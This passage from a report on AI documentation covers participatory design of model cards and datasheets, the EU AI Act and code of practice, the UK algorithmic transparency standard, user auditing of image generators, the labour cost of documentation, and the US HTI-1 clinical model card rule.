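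Each session lasted an hour. Participants first described the questions an ideal document about a model would answer. They then chose one of five kinds of document and thought aloud while reading a completed example. The choices were datasheets, Google's model cards and Data Cards, Microsoft's Transparency Notes, which explain how a product works and where it may fail, and Meta's System Cards, which describe a whole system such as the Instagram feed. Finally, the researchers presented imaginary scenarios and asked how companies could be held accountable for their systems. Asking about the ideal document first was sensible because participants could state their needs before they saw the headings of an existing form.

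The researchers sorted the participants' complaints into four barriers to protecting people from harm. The first is that companies treat affected people as a secondary audience. Participants found that the documents covered what engineers need to know, such as the training data and accuracy, but included little about how customers would use a model. One attorney said that a model card for face recognition "divorces the conversation from the uses of the model". A civil society researcher was glad to see error rates for different groups but pointed out that "a more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better". Another participant noticed that the System Card for the Instagram feed gave only some of the rules for choosing posts, and wanted the full list to work out which rules might harm which groups.

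The second barrier is selective publication. Participants suspected that companies publish documents for well-developed, low-risk models and keep quiet about the ones that most need outside criticism. Companies also have a legal reason to keep quiet, since a written record of a possible harm could be used to show that they knew about it. Several participants who had advised technology companies had found them more willing to consult on finished models than on questionable ideas. Participants wanted documents for work in progress, with different facts in them, including who had defined the problem, what employees had to achieve to be promoted and how much the data labellers earned.

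Participants also thought that tool makers rely too much on transparency. One called it the least controversial thing that campaigners and policy makers can request, but said it is not always clear what anyone does with the information. An attorney who read the Transparency Note for a product that detects sentiment in text thought the limitations it listed were so serious that the company should not be selling the product. Others feared that a thin document would help a company release a harmful system sooner.

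The last barrier is that documents can shift responsibility onto the people who use a system. One participant objected that a Transparency Note seemed to make customers responsible for "smart choices" when it should have explained the choices Microsoft had made for them. Another thought its example of an ambiguous sentence was too tidy, and that slang in which the same insult can be praise or abuse would have better shown readers how easily the model goes wrong.

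Consulting these readers could fix some of the faults. If the maker of the hiring model invited an applicants' group to help draft its model card, the group could ask for a section on how employers use the scores and for realistic examples of mistakes. But the group could not make the firm publish a card for an earlier model that performed badly, or make an employer stop using the current one. Kawakami and colleagues therefore call for changes in policy as well as design, including incentives for companies to let civil society groups examine systems early.

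The researchers worked for a technology company during the study, and some people refused to take part because they objected to industry-funded research. The researchers think their sample may therefore lean towards people who are hopeful about the industry's efforts. If so, a broader sample might have been harsher. The study is also less direct evidence about regulators and affected people than about campaigners. The six attorneys had practised or studied AI regulation but were not necessarily officials who enforce it, and the researchers did not recruit anyone specifically because a system had harmed them.

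### A card for judging how risky a system is

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and, among those it permits, imposes the strictest duties on high-risk ones. In *The landscape of data and AI documentation approaches*, Micheli, Hupont and colleagues (2023) expect that several groups will depend on technical documents under the law. These include staff who check their own company's product, outside bodies that certify products and authorities that monitor the market.

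Model cards are not ideal for identifying a system's risk category under the EU AI Act, because the category depends largely on how people use the system. A firm could sell the same interview-scoring model to an employer that wants to rank applicants and to a website where people practise for interviews. The first use is high-risk, since the Act lists systems for evaluating job candidates, but the second probably is not. *Use case cards* (Hupont, Fernández-Llorca and colleagues, 2024) presents a document that describes one use of a system. Three of the four researchers worked at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

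A use case card has a table and a diagram. The table covers the intended purpose, the people involved, the main steps and any open problems, including foreseeable misuse. The diagram shows people as stick figures and the system's functions as ovals, following the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard for describing software.

Six people developed the card in a two-day workshop: two Commission policy experts with legal training, three Commission scientific officers and an outside specialist in UML and user experience. The officers and the specialist began with a three-hour tutorial and three examples in ordinary UML, including one of a camera that takes a picture when everyone smiles. The group then compared the standard table with the information needed under the draft AI Act. They found that the table had no field for the type of product, the area of application or whether the system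 served as a safety component, any of which can affect the risk category.

On the second day, the group added the three fields and wrote lists of possible answers based on the law's annexes. It also added a field that the law does not require, for the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, so that officials could track beneficial uses. Participants then rewrote the three examples in the new format and made two more cards. One policy idea from the workshop was a public collection of cards where small companies with few lawyers could see how similar systems had been classified.

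One of the new cards, for a phone app that tells blind people what is around them and names familiar people in view, shows how the added fields help. Social assistance of this kind is not a high-risk area, but the app also recognises faces, so the card lists a second area, remote biometric identification, which is high-risk. To stay out of the high-risk category, a company would have to remove face recognition. A regulator can learn this from two lines of the table without knowing how any of the models work.

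These additions clearly incorporate input, but the policy experts had less choice than "co-design" implies, because Hupont and colleagues had already noticed that UML matched the law's requirements and decided to build on it. The scientific officers asked the questions and took notes during the workshop, so only the two policy experts were clearly future readers with no role in running it.

The researchers then sent a questionnaire to 11 scientists who contribute to EU digital policy, most of whom had technical backgrounds. They looked at three completed cards and gave average ratings, out of five, of 4.09 for ease of understanding, 4.18 for relevance to the AI Act and 3.82 for providing the information needed to assess risk. Five thought an important field was missing, and three wanted to remove something. Some participants confused AI systems with use cases, which software engineers are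 used to distinguishing but many other people are not. Hupont and colleagues replied that most of the missing information could go under "open issues", and defended the fields and the diagram that participants had wanted to drop. They report no changes to the card after this round.

The questionnaire measured opinions of finished cards. A stronger test would give officials a description of a system, with or without a card, and check how often they chose the right risk category. The researchers postponed tests with AI companies and users. They also list society among the card's intended readers, although neither the workshop nor the questionnaire involved anyone as a member of the public.

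Certifiers also influenced the cards proposed in *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023), which cover the use case, data collection, model development and operation. The use case card requires a developer to justify why a solution without AI would not be good enough. The AI Act does not explicitly require this; the idea came from discussions with several certification bodies. The hiring firm would have to explain why an employer needs a model to score interviews at all. This is closer to the question the Örebro repair workers raised about their own workplace than to anything in a standard model card.

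### The European form for general-purpose models

The EU consulted far more people about its Model Documentation Form, which covers general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The form is part of a code of practice published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act's documentation duties for these models.

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and more than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, according to the European Commission, including model providers, small companies, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups. Participants could comment on three successive drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The first draft had separate lists of what providers must document for authorities and for companies that build products on a model. By the third draft, the experts had combined the lists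 into a single form, which mainly made the work easier for providers.

In the final form, each item is marked for one or more of three readers: the EU's AI Office, national authorities and companies that build on the model. There is no column for the public, and the code only encourages providers to consider publishing some of the information.

The main complaint about the process was that companies had better access than everyone else. In 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl objected that model providers had attended special workshops with the experts in charge, while civil society groups mostly had to make their points in large online meetings. Meeting providers separately was practical because they would have to fill in the form and could explain which facts they record. But affected people also have distinct knowledge, and a group that can only submit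 a question to a crowded meeting has little chance to explain it. The figure of 1,000 contributors does not show which of them changed a field in the form. The experts decided what to accept, so even the best-connected company was consulted without sharing control.

### What the AI Act requires on participation

People can be involved both when a form is drafted and when it is used. In *Participatory AI and the EU AI Act*, Ullstein, Jarvers and colleagues (2025) examined whether the law requires companies to involve people in the AI systems themselves. They left out the code of practice because it was still being drafted.

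An EU law opens with recitals, which explain its purpose but are not binding, followed by binding articles. Ullstein and colleagues searched the AI Act's 180 recitals for words such as "stakeholder", "affected" and "consult", and checked by hand those that the search had missed. Twelve recitals describe some form of participation by people who use a system or are subject to it. Eight of these involve informing people, and five go further, suggesting that people be consulted or involved; one does both. The researchers then compared the recitals with the related articles.

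| Subject | Suggestion in the recitals | Duty in the articles |
|---|---|---|
| Managing risks | Providers should involve experts and outside stakeholders when relevant | No mention of participation |
| Assessing effects on fundamental rights | Organisations that use a high-risk system could involve relevant stakeholders | No mention of participation |
| Fairness and diversity | Developers should include diverse actors | Data must be sufficiently representative, but people need not take part |
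| Use of AI at work | Employers should inform workers | Employers must inform workers and their representatives |
| Voluntary codes of conduct | Stakeholders should participate | Codes may promote participation, but no company has to adopt one |

Under the articles, an employer must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them, but does not have to consult them. This is informing, the third rung of Arnstein's ladder. The EU's data protection law goes slightly further by requiring an organisation that assesses the risks of processing personal data to seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate".

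Companies can involve people more than the AI Act requires. Ullstein and colleagues reviewed the duties for high-risk systems and found 29 passages that offer an opportunity for participation, which they grouped into risk management, data governance, resilience testing, information and impact assessment. They counted a passage if outsiders could contribute knowledge that the company's team lacks. For example, a provider has to identify foreseeable misuse of its system, and affected people might think of kinds that its engineers would miss. Outsiders could contribute something to most duties, though, so the 29 passages are better read as a list of ideas than as evidence that lawmakers wanted participation.

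The Act requires companies to write detailed technical documentation for high-risk systems, but Ullstein and colleagues note that academics and civil society groups generally have no right to see it. Even a form designed with these groups would be of little use to them if they couldn't read the completed copies. The researchers call the Act a missed opportunity and recommend that the technical standards now being written to support it include stronger incentives for participation.

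### Patients on a panel about health data

Patients and members of the public had a vote in the Delphi study behind the STANDING Together recommendations for health datasets. Of the 29 final recommendations, 18 are for people who document datasets and 11 are for people who use them to build or test AI. They are meant to reveal whether a dataset leaves out or misrepresents some groups of patients, because a model trained on it may work badly for those groups.

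The makers of Healthsheet interviewed experts, whereas Alderman and colleagues put patients and the public on the same panel as professionals and gave each person an equal vote. Members of the public made up about 16 percent of the panel on average, which would be about 30 people in a round as large as the first.

A share of this size lets patients and the public be heard but gives them little power over the result. Suppose an item needs 80 percent agreement and everyone votes. An item that all the professionals supported would pass with 84 percent even if every member of the public opposed it. An item that every member of the public supported would still need the votes of about 76 percent of the professionals, or about 64 percent if the threshold were 70 percent. Patients and the public could therefore get an item passed only by persuading most of the professionals, which they had a chance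 to do in written comments between rounds and in the final discussion.

The published record of changes to each item is better evidence that participants' input was used than most tool makers provide. However, an item can change because a doctor, a data scientist and a patient all dislike it, so the record of a joint vote is weaker evidence of patients' own influence. To measure that influence, researchers would have to report each group's votes separately and note who first proposed each change.

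Helping to draft the recommendations did not give patients any control over whether others followed them. A hospital that publishes a dataset can ignore the recommendations unless a journal, funder or regulator requires them.

### A public record in two tiers

The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template in which a public body describes an algorithmic tool, its purpose and its role in decisions. It is the best available test of whether early consultation leads to use, because the government asked members of the public what they wanted before it wrote the standard, and completed records are public.

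In 2021, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then the government's expert body on the subject, commissioned the research firm BritainThinks to work with 36 members of the public over three weeks. Most of them knew little about algorithms in government, so the researchers gave them information and examples before asking what a public body should disclose. This avoided the problem that Arnstein saw in surveys, where people chose between options without knowing what else was possible. Participants wanted a lot of information to be available, but they did not all want to read it. They wanted a short, simple explanation for people affected by a tool, and expected journalists and other experts to examine the details for everyone else.

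The government built this distinction into the standard. Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* describes a first tier with a plain-language summary for the general public and a second tier with detailed information for experts. An applicant for a government job could read in the first tier that a model scores interviews and why the department uses it, while a journalist could find the technical description in the second. The two tiers also address part of the complaint that participants made to Kawakami and colleagues, that one document cannot serve every reader.

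The government continued to consult people after the first version of the standard appeared in November 2021. According to its account for the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation, it tried the standard with public bodies in the first half of 2022 to find out what to change and what help teams needed. It also invited public comments and spoke with nearly 100 representatives of private companies, since suppliers often hold the information a department needs for its record. It published a draft revision for comment in October and issued the updated standard in January 2023. By then, the trials had produced six published records, including some from police forces and regulators.

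Few more records followed at first. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 in January 2025, more than three years after the first version of the standard. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article about the standard on the website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, gives a figure of 125 by April 2026.

In 2025, publishing records became mandatory for central government departments and many of the public bodies attached to them. The government also promised to publish, by the end of the year, a record for every tool covered by the rules that its departments had identified by March, and the article reports that it did. The public consultation and the two-tier format both dated from 2021, so they cannot by themselves explain an increase that came more than three years later. The new requirement and deadline coincided with the increase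 and are a much more likely cause.

The early consultation still gave the public a summary that officials might not have thought to write, and the later trials may have made the duty easier to meet. But however well the template suited members of the public, they could not make departments fill it in. The increase is also only in the number of records produced, and there is no matching figure for how many people have opened a record, understood it or used it to challenge a decision.

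Members of the public in the 2021 study also expected public bodies to tell people directly when an algorithm might affect them. A central collection of records is less helpful here, because a job applicant has no reason to look for a record unless she already suspects that a department uses a model. She may never see the information, even if the template includes the right details.

The British government is still revising the standard. Estonia translated and tested it, which provided some evidence of how it works under another administration. *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Arriagada and Garrido, 2024) described cases from Chile, the EU and the UK. The British government then asked a group of international experts for a review and is considering their recommendations. It is also studying how public sector teams handle completing a record. These efforts involve experts and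 the people who produce records more than the public, for whom the first tier is intended.

### End users as auditors

WeAudit lets ordinary users test AI systems that generate images from text and write the reports themselves, to find harmful outputs that a company's own staff would overlook. When designing it, Deng and colleagues involved both the people who would run the tests and the company employees who would read the results.

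The researchers began with 11 users aged 18 to 80, ten of whom had never used such a system. The users looked for harmful pictures with an ordinary interface, then tried three rough prototypes: a side-by-side view of two sets of pictures, a sample report and a classification of possible harms. The researchers also interviewed seven people in industry who already used crowdsourcing websites to pay members of the public to test their products.

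Users and industry practitioners both influenced the tool. All 11 users liked comparing pictures side by side, so this became the main screen. The classification of harms was less successful. Browsing abstract categories distracted people from the task, and one user feared it would stifle creativity. The researchers replaced it with a collection of 50 examples, shown a few at a time, each with an explanation and a prompt to think of something similar from the user's own life. Users had also sensed that a picture was wrong without being able to explain why, while the practitioners needed to know what a user had seen, why it was harmful and to whom. The report form has a separate question for each. Users asked for a way to discuss their findings, and the practitioners wanted other people to check them, so the researchers added a forum and a checking procedure.

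In the main trial, 45 students at an American university used WeAudit for 40 minutes and submitted 164 reports. The students spent 83 percent of their time on the comparison screen, and about three quarters of the reports compared pictures generated from different descriptions. One student from Pakistan at first saw nothing wrong with pictures of "Pakistani people", then noticed that those of "Indian people" were of much higher quality.

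The examples helped people get started but also narrowed their search. Students who looked at more examples found and reported problems at a higher rate, but many of their reports were close variations on those examples. Race and gender accounted for more than two thirds of the labels for affected groups. The screen showed which subjects other people had neglected, and 12 students said this encouraged them to try something new. However, nobody reported a problem that combined, for instance, age and sexual orientation.

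The researchers paid 84 people from a crowdsourcing website to check the reports. On average, about 80 percent of the checkers understood why the reporter found a result harmful. For a few reports, most checkers did not see the harm, although every member of the research team did. Deng and colleagues suspect that these reports came from students in minority groups that were poorly represented among the checkers. A majority vote can therefore discard the knowledge a company hoped to gain by asking a wider range of people, much as a Delphi threshold can remove an item that matters only to patients.

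Ten industry practitioners then reviewed the tool and the students' reports, and said they could act on them. All ten could imagine using the side-by-side view when working with users. They also valued the forum, where people gave reasons for disagreeing. Three of the ten had taken part in the first interviews, so those three were partly judging a response to their own requests.

These results show that WeAudit can produce reports that their intended readers like. The researchers did not compare it with a simpler tool, so they cannot tell how many of the problems the students would have found without it, or how much the collaboration improved the design. The students were younger and better educated than many of the people who helped plan the tool; the researchers chose them partly to avoid burdening marginalised communities with an early version. The practitioners were not responsible for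 the image generator in the trial, and the researchers did not track whether any report led to a repair.

The trial also raised the question of payment. Students tried about five sets of descriptions for every report they submitted, and some who wrote few reports wrote ones the practitioners found especially valuable. A company that paid by the report would get much of this work for free, but paying by the hour might lead some people to only pretend to search. Eight of the ten practitioners began to reconsider what counts as productive work in an audit.

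Companies would still decide which problems to fix. Several practitioners said they would prioritise reports that had surprised other users, and one explained that these could attract media attention. Deng and colleagues point out that this serves a company's reputation more than the people the pictures misrepresent. They suggest that future versions should help users organise independently of the companies they audit.

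Shen and colleagues' Model Card Authoring Toolkit lets users make decisions about a model as well as comment on it. It helps members of an online community compare possible versions of the model and discuss which best fits their values. In workshops, members of the English and Dutch Wikipedia communities used it to agree on the threshold for a model that predicts the quality of contributions.

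## How documentation creates work that may go unread

When a regulator, patient or campaigner wants a fact included in a document, somebody else has to provide it. This work can be worthwhile if people use the information, but if the intended readers never open the document or cannot act on it, the producer has spent hours on it and nobody benefits.

### What the producer has to do

Suppose the data engineer at the hiring firm has to complete a datasheet for her interview recordings. Some questions, such as "For what purpose was the dataset created?", would take her only a few minutes because she already knows the answer. But the datasheet has about fifty questions, many with follow-ups, and a colleague who has never seen the data needs more explanation than she does.

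For other questions the engineer has to hunt for records. One datasheet question is who collected the data and "how were they compensated". If a contractor hired the people who labelled the recordings, the pay rates are in the contractor's files, which she may have no right to see. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues found that many dataset documentation tools are designed as if such information were easy to access. One of their examples is Croissant-RAI, a machine-readable format with fields for the annotators' demographics, instructions and devices. A producer can fill these in only if someone recorded the details at the time.

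Some questions call for ethical judgement. CrowdWorkSheets, a framework for documenting how crowdworkers labelled a dataset, includes the question "Are there certain perspectives that would be harmful to include?" The engineer would have to decide, for instance, whether recruiters who dislike hesitant speech should label the recordings. She can't look up the answer, and her technical training has not prepared her to make this judgement.

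A general template also leaves the producer to work out what each question means for her data. The question "What do the instances that comprise the dataset represent?" is easy to answer for a folder of photographs. In the hiring data, an instance could be a whole interview, a single answer or an applicant, and the choice affects every count that follows. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues found that even tool makers who acknowledge that no single design suits everyone often leave users to adapt the tools themselves. Specialised versions for art or health data reduce this work, but they are less useful in other fields and make datasets harder to compare.

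Finally, the datasheet may also need upkeep. The question "Will the dataset be updated" has follow-ups about how often and by whom. If the answer is yes, someone has to revise the datasheet whenever the firm adds recordings or deletes those of an applicant who has withdrawn consent. This work continues for as long as the dataset exists, while the rest can end when the engineer finishes the form.

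### How long a FactSheet takes

Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues cite six to 24 hours as the time needed to create a FactSheet template. The figure comes from *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency*, in which three IBM researchers followed a healthcare AI organisation as it documented four models over three months. In that study, it is the time each team member spent on both the template and the FactSheet itself, including meetings, so the total is higher when several people work on a document. Two people spent 15 and 24 hours, 39 in total, documenting a set of models for fraud investigators. Three people spent a total of 33 hours documenting a model that predicts the risk of death during a hospital stay. The lowest figure, six to eight hours, is for one person whose FactSheet was unfinished. These figures exclude the time readers spent giving feedback.

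Much of this work was finding facts and meeting readers rather than writing. One team member spent a lot of her time reading documents she turned out not to need, because she didn't know where the facts were. The burden that team members mentioned most often was finding time to meet readers. One data scientist tried to save time by starting from an example on IBM's website without first finding out what readers needed, but the team had to rewrite much of the result. Later teams started from the first team's template, which shortened their work.

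Consulting readers can also make a form longer. The first team added several fields after talking to its readers, yet seven of the ten readers interviewed about the finished FactSheets still wanted more. A product manager wanted prices and a list of customers, a regulatory specialist wanted the known risks, and a data scientist wanted a history of past evaluations. Each request makes sense for that reader but gives the producer another question to answer. A tool maker who consults only readers could design a form that no producer has time to complete.

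### Who pays and who gains

According to Winecoff and Bogen, practitioners accept that the benefits of documentation can outweigh the effort, but the person who writes it is often not the one who benefits. A writer spends hours on a document so that a colleague, customer or auditor can save time or avoid a mistake. Employers add to the problem when they promote engineers for shipping products and give them little credit for documentation. Companies typically prioritize documentation only when a regulation or a client requires it.

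A producer short of time can save herself work in ways that readers may not notice until later. She can copy answers from the datasheet for last year's recordings, as some of Google's dataset teams did with Data Cards, even where those answers are wrong for the new recordings. She can leave a field blank to avoid chasing the contractor. If she puts off the form until the end of the project, she has to reconstruct decisions from memory, which takes longer and leads to errors. Once the model is on sale, she has little reason to update the datasheet, so it may go on describing recordings that the firm has deleted.

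*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites a study of 45 practitioners from 28 organisations in which incomplete and outdated documentation was a major concern. The study also found that the documentation of public datasets was "never sufficient for model teams to understand the data". Readers who have learned not to trust documentation may ask a colleague instead, which gives producers even less reason to write it well.

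For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger, Marquis and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners on four teams at a large technology company. The interviews took place in the summer of 2020, before engineers commonly used language models to draft documents, so they are best read as evidence of past practice. After a first interview, the researchers gave participants a 15-page Word document containing all 51 datasheet questions, asked them to answer for a dataset they had used recently, and then interviewed them again.

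"Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork," one data scientist said. Another thought one-line answers would be enough, and many participants answered that briefly. Several answered only "Yes" when asked whether and how older versions of the data would remain available. Five said there were no tasks for which their dataset should not be used. Many did not explain terms that an outsider would not understand.

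Participants did see some value in documentation, especially if they had suffered from the lack of it. One team had begun writing its own short datasheets after someone built a model on data of undocumented origin. The team may have been willing to do this work because it had needed documentation that didn't exist.

Heger and colleagues did not intend the exercise as a test of datasheets, whose creators recommend adapting the questions and answering them in stages. Participants received the whole list at once, which probably made the task seem heavier than it would in normal use. But they did not have to do the further work of keeping their answers up to date.

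### How complete published cards are

Published documents have similar gaps. Winecoff and Bogen cite a count, from 2024 or earlier, in which fewer than 30 percent of model cards included evaluation results, although these were the core of the original proposal. Many cards also omitted limitations and unsuitable uses. Some public documentation gave the wrong licence, which could lead a developer to break the real terms unknowingly.

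The 2026 review by Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues summarises two earlier studies of dataset documentation, one of cards on Hugging Face and one of datasets presented at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The most popular datasets generally had completed cards, but the vast majority did not. The existing documentation covered the structure and function of the data in much more detail than social or ethical questions, which producers answered minimally or not at all.

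This is to be expected, since an engineer can copy the number of recordings from the file itself but has to think about whom the recordings might harm. An empty card doesn't always matter, since many datasets online probably have hardly any users. Popular datasets are better documented, perhaps because producers write more when they expect readers, or because good documentation helps a dataset become popular.

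### Whether readers use the documents

One participant told Heger and colleagues that "most people glance at the wiki page" and then book a meeting to ask their questions. Others admitted doing the same. Winecoff and Bogen found similar habits in other studies, including one in which user interface designers preferred talking to data scientists. A quick look can still help if it leads to better questions, but it saves the producer less time than if the document made the meeting unnecessary. Winecoff and Bogen also describe a study in which many non-technical practitioners could not identify a model's basic purpose from its documentation.

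The readers of the IBM FactSheets were more positive. Nine of the ten preferred them to the documentation they had used before. A consultant liked having an approved description she could copy into a client's document, and the regulatory specialist expected to avoid three meetings with five or six people. However, the researchers had given these readers access to the FactSheets for the interviews, so the study does not show how many would have opened one at work.

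Boyd's thesis, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020), the basis for the 2021 paper, tested whether a datasheet changes what engineers notice. Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers and students an imaginary request from a chain of jewellery shops that wanted to detect faces on its security cameras, then recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Everyone received 171 photographs, in which Boyd had deliberately included too many white people and men. Eleven people, chosen at random, also got a datasheet. Participants thought aloud for about 25 minutes while planning their approach, then answered increasingly direct questions, the last of which was about ethical or legal problems.

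Ten of the 11 people given a datasheet read at least part of it. Seven of the 11 raised an ethical issue before the interviewer asked anything, compared with four of the 12 without a datasheet. Four of those seven first did so while reading the datasheet. One engineer read the whole datasheet in order and joked about the sections that didn't seem to matter, but on reading that nobody had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in it, said, "Now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." The one participant who never mentioned an ethical issue, even when asked directly, had been given a datasheet but didn't open it.

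The groups were small, and if the datasheet had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five. Participants were paid and a researcher watched them, so the high reading rate is weak evidence of how many engineers would open a datasheet at work. Boyd also wrote the datasheet carefully and included a warning about the lack of diversity in the photographs, which a hurried producer might have left out.

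Winecoff and Bogen write that both groups struggled to develop concrete actions to address the problems they noticed. Boyd's thesis supports a narrower conclusion, because too few participants proposed remedies unprompted for the groups to be compared. In the interviews, most participants considered changing the mix of faces but disagreed about the goal. Some wanted equal numbers from each group, some wanted to match the American population or the shops' customers, and others wanted the model to be equally accurate for everyone. Many worried about privacy and consent, but only two considered doing anything specific about them. An engineer can learn from a datasheet that most of the faces are white and male, but still has to decide what a fair dataset would look like and persuade someone to pay for it.

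### When a document pays for itself

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the share of people who open a document. It saves more time than it costs if:

people exposed × share who open it × hours saved per reading > hours spent

People are "exposed" if the document is available to them when they choose or use a system. The table gives four invented cases, with numbers of people rounded up to the next whole number.

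| Hours spent | Hours saved per reading | Readings needed to break even | Share who open it | People who must be exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.5 | 24 | 2% | 1,200 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 24 | 50% | 48 |
| 39 | 0.5 | 78 | 2% | 3,900 |
| 39 | 15 | 3 | 50% | 6 |

If an engineer spends 12 hours on a datasheet and each reading saves half an hour, 24 people have to read it to make up for the time she spent. If she has 48 colleagues, half of them would have to open it. If only 2 percent of people open it, it has to reach 1,200 people. A low rate is plausible, since clinicians have rarely opened the model cards available to them.

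The last two rows use the 39 hours that two people spent on the fraud investigators' FactSheet. In the last row, each reading saves three one-hour meetings of five people, roughly what the regulatory specialist hoped for, so three readings are enough to make up for those 39 hours. A long document can therefore save more time than it takes to produce, even with only a handful of readers, if it replaces time-consuming work. This is one reason to ask readers what they would have to do without it.

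The calculation leaves out rare but serious harms. Suppose the datasheet has a 1 percent chance of stopping the firm from training a model on recordings it has no right to use, and rebuilding the model would take 2,000 hours. The expected saving is 20 hours, more than the 12 hours spent, even if nobody else reads the datasheet. But nobody knows the real probability, and a tool maker could justify almost any form by guessing a high enough one.

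The formula also leaves out the value of documents as audit evidence. An auditor may be the only person who ever opens a record of how the firm labelled its data, but may need it badly because examining the finished model would not reveal this. Nor does the formula count the benefit to an applicant who uses a document to challenge an unfair score. Among the drawbacks, it ignores upkeep and the damage a wrong answer can do. It also adds everyone's hours together, so a document can save the firm time overall even if the engineer who wrote it loses time.

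### Effort as the purpose

Gebru and colleagues, who proposed datasheets, would object to counting the producer's hours only as a burden, because they want dataset creators to put effort into reflecting on what they are doing. On this view, a datasheet that nobody reads could still be worthwhile if answering its questions led the engineer to collect recordings from older applicants before training began.

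There is some evidence that writing documentation prompts people to think about their work. Several of Heger and colleagues' participants found the documentation questions thought-provoking, and one was glad to see people who work with data considering them "even if they don't know how to answer". A member of one FactSheet team said that the template forced the team to answer questions it might have thought about but had never documented. A Google team rethought its set of biographies while writing a Data Card.

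Effort spent on documentation does not reliably lead to reflection. Most of Heger and colleagues' participants did not connect the documentation questions with the responsible use of AI until the interviewers prompted them, and some needed prompting more than once. One participant objected to "speculating on potential impact". Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues found that makers of reflection-based tools tended to publish them without evidence that the tools made anyone more reflective, though researchers later tested some of the better-known ones.

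The argument for reflection also applies to only part of the work. Deciding whose voices are missing from the recordings may change how the engineer collects more, but searching three shared drives for a contractor's invoice probably won't. A tool maker could therefore remove much of the searching and retyping and keep the questions that require thought. Talking to producers is a good way to find out which questions those are, as long as the tool maker doesn't drop every question that producers find difficult.

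### How automation moves the work to checking

Producers often ask for automation, and it works well for some facts. Software can record a model's version, a dataset's size and the date of its last change more reliably than a busy engineer. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues cite DataDoc Analyzer, a program that examines the documentation of scientific datasets and processes a new document in about a minute.

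Some of the time that automation saves is spent on checking. Open Datasheets, which presents a partly automated tool, acknowledges that people still have to review the results and make decisions under an organisation's policies. When a language model writes part of the documentation, someone has to check that part for invented facts. The Dataset Nutrition Label has a module that compares a dataset with a trusted reference, so someone has to make sure the reference is accurate. Automation also makes some choices harder to see. Goods, Google's system for organising internal datasets, automatically leaves out many types of "uninteresting" dataset, and a person whose data it omits may not know there is anything to check.

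Suppose a language model drafts the datasheet for the interview recordings and writes that every speaker agreed to this use of their voice. To check this, the engineer needs the same consent records she would have needed to write the answer herself. A software agent could search for them, but someone would still have to arrange access with the firm and its contractor and deal with any missing forms. If she skips the check, the reader may be worse off than with a blank field, which at least shows that nobody has answered the question.

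Automation can also leave the most important parts of a document out of date. Winecoff and Bogen point out that documenting the reasons behind design decisions is hard to automate, though those reasons are often crucial for judging possible harm. If software updates the figures every night and nobody revises the explanations, a datasheet could give the correct number of recordings next to a two-year-old account of why the firm chose them.

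## The US model card rule for clinical software, 2023 to 2026

From 1 January 2025, a US federal rule required developers of certified health record software to provide a kind of model card for each predictive tool they supplied. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which issued the rule, decided in October 2026 to withdraw the requirement, partly because clinicians had rarely opened the cards. Some commenters on the plan replied that the real readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor software.

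### What developers had to provide

ONC certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals must use certified software to take part in certain Medicare programmes. ONC's proposal in the Federal Register (2025) cites a 2021 survey in which 96 percent of hospitals and 78 percent of physicians had a certified system. A condition of certification therefore affects software in nearly every US hospital.

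ONC proposed the model card requirement in April 2023 and released the final rule, known as HTI-1, that December. The rule took effect on 11 March 2024, according to ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule*, but developers had until January 2025 to supply the cards. The rule covers tools that learn patterns from data and produce a prediction, classification or recommendation. ONC's *What New CDS Regulation Means for You* (2024), a guide for clinicians, gives the examples of models that predict sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), readmission to hospital or a missed appointment. Language models that write clinical notes also count.

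For each of these tools, the software had to have fields for 31 facts, which ONC calls "source attributes". Simpler tools that follow fixed rules, such as a reminder to book a follow-up appointment within 12 weeks, needed only 13. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post about the end of the requirement, summarises the 31 attributes by subject. The table adds a question that each subject might help a hospital answer when considering a sepsis alert.

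| Subject of the attributes | A question for the hospital |
|---|---|
| Who built the tool and who paid for it | Does the funder gain if doctors order more tests? |
| Intended use and patients | Is the alert meant for children as well as adults? |
| Known risks and limits | When should doctors ignore it? |
| Training data | Do the patients in the data resemble ours? |
| Validation and performance | How many of its alerts will be false alarms? |
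| Maintenance and monitoring | Who will notice if it becomes less accurate? |

A doctor who receives an alert might want to know how often such alerts are wrong, but probably doesn't need the funder's name. Most of these questions come up when a hospital is deciding whether to turn the tool on.

Developers also had to identify any characteristics, such as race, sex or disability, that a tool used as inputs. Under a separate duty, they had to analyse and reduce each tool's risks, including those to fairness, safety and privacy, and publish a summary of how they did so.

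The requirement had gaps. Developers had to keep the attributes complete only for tools they supplied. If a hospital built a model or bought one from another company, its record software had to provide the 31 fields, but someone other than the software's developer had to fill them in. HIMSS, a professional society for health information technology, expected a government task force on AI to take up the question of these tools, according to its *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Developers could also enter "unknown" for some attributes. ONC advised clinicians to treat missing information as a signal about a tool's quality.

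### The readers ONC had in mind

In its guide for clinicians, ONC told them to ask their managers and software developers to "show me the source attributes!" The law firm Mintz wrote in *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the attributes were meant to help users decide for themselves whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe.

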